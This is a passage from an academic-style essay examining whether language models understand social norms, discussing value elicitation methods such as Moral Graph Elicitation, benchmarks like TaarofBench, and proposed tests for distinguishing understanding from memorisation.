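One could give models and temporary office workers the same job and the same files for several weeks, and count how often each confuses contexts or fails to ask for clarification. It would count against Sterken and Kirkpatrick if the models improved as they learned about the office, and in their favor if the models kept making the same errors with all the relevant background available. Few existing tests come close to this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audits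 benchmarks, checking among other things whether they reward requests for clarification, and concludes that they give too little weight to how systems behave in use.

### Giving values a structure

Developers often tell a model to be helpful. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean giving them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the instruction gives the model no reliable way to decide, so the model falls back on patterns from its training. Records of people's choices are no better, because they show what someone chose but not why. A person who scrolls through videos all evening may value them or be addicted.

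Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which represent values and norms in a structured form that includes the reasons for them and the links between them. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what people say. A norm would also have to be connected to something a community treats as binding, which would exclude passing trends.

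Their most detailed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which some of the same researchers developed. A language model interviews people about questions like how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks them to go beyond slogans and describe what they would pay attention to, such as whether she can consult mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and these comparisons form a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the outcome were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

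This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but not that a system using it understands values better. Edelman and colleagues describe such approaches as "still mostly theoretical". Structure also doesn't remove the need for interpretation, because someone still has to decide who counts as a trusted mentor. McDowell would say the same about "rude", however many links the word has. The interviews also rely on a language model to tell a value from a slogan, which requires a similar judgement to the one that ordinary text supposedly can't guarantee.

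The case for structure is stronger for checking a system. If a model gives bad advice, people could inspect its values and find the one it misapplied. To test whether structure also improves judgement, researchers could give the same model the same values and reasons, once as a graph and once as prose, and compare its decisions on new cases. Prose could also do well, since Qwen3.5-4B reflected local norms much more often after just listing them in words.

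### Does understanding require something at stake?

Sterken and Kirkpatrick note that a language model has no face to protect. Unlike a person, it can't lose a friend by misjudging a remark. One could argue that this alone keeps it from understanding politeness, because knowing what an insult is includes knowing what it is like to be bothered by one. However, outsiders often understand practices they don't take part in. An atheist can use "blasphemous" correctly, and anthropologists explain rituals they don't believe in.

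These outsiders are weaker evidence than they seem. The atheist has things he would hate to see mocked, and the anthropologist usually lives for a time among the people she describes, who can correct her. Kommers and colleagues, following Geertz, hold that a good account needs both the participant's view and the analyst's. In gambling, for example, the participant talks about hitting it big, while an analyst such as an AI researcher might talk about sparse rewards. Models have been trained on plenty of text by both kinds of writer, but they have never risked money on a bet.

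If having a stake improves people's judgement, models should do worst where answers depend on what someone stands to gain or lose. The stories about favours on a Chinese campus offer some support, since most of the models underestimated how differently the giver and the recipient see a favour. But the students in that study weren't giving or receiving anything either. They imagined being on one side, and a model might learn to do that equally well. If a model matched people across many such tasks, a stake would not be necessary to make these judgements. Someone could still argue that it is necessary for understanding, but that would be a claim about what "understanding" means, which no further test could settle.

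### New cases and the scholar who has never visited

Williams's standard for understanding was the ability to judge new cases, since someone who had merely memorised a community's verdicts would go wrong on them. Cases that are new enough are hard to find, because even an unusual scenario can have familiar parts. For example, few people have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, but many have written about how cramped elevators are.

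Researchers could instead create a new practice. Suppose thirty strangers work together for two months, until they have their own word for a kind of bad behaviour. Researchers then give a model the group's messages up to a certain date and have it predict whether the group would apply the word to later incidents. If its predictions matched the members' verdicts about as often as the members agreed with each other, even when the wording of an incident was misleading, memorisation couldn't explain the result. The model might still have found a neutral pattern in the verdicts, but researchers could try to state that pattern and test whether it predicts them.

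The obvious human counterpart to a model is someone who reads the same messages without ever meeting the group. Most people would say that a scholar who has read widely about Iran but never been there understands a good deal about taarof, even if she gets it wrong with her first taxi driver. By that standard, it would be unfair to give a model no credit until it matches native speakers.

But the scholar's knowledge doesn't come only from books. She has accepted and refused gifts all her life, and she draws on this experience when she reads about Persian gift-giving. Her success shows that someone who has lived in one culture can come to understand another by reading, but not that text is enough by itself. Adding a group of people to TaarofBench who have read about taarof but never practised it would help measure how much people like her can learn from reading.

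### Could any result change their minds?

Defenders of the models complain that a sceptic can dismiss any success as imitation. Pock and colleagues consider the objection that a model's words have only the meaning people ascribe to them. They reply that one could say the same about other humans, which leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. This reply is too quick, because other people have bodies and upbringings like ours, which give us reasons beyond conversation to think they mean what they say. Those reasons don't apply to models, but that doesn't prove that models understand nothing.

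A sceptic can answer the complaint by saying in advance which failures he expects. Sterken and Kirkpatrick come close to this by listing eleven requirements that researchers could turn into tests, such as noticing misunderstandings and keeping the assumptions of different conversations separate. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness believes instead that behaviour alone could never be enough. That position is respectable, but he shouldn't then give low scores as his reason for it.

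Defenders can be just as hard to refute, because they can credit every success to understanding and blame every failure on the prompt or the training data. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that finds nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that before calling this an error, we might read it as a sign of a moral outlook that exists in society. Almost any view has adherents somewhere, so on this approach hardly any verdict a model gave could show that it had failed to grasp morality.

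Questions about a named group avoid this problem. If a model misjudges what Algerians think of flirting, its answer is still wrong even if it fits another country. Defenders who blame the prompt for a model's failure are sometimes right, as the Persian versions of the taarof scenes showed, but they should test the claim by naming a prompt they expect to work and accepting the result if it doesn't. Eriksson and colleagues set an example by registering their main predictions before they tested the newer models.
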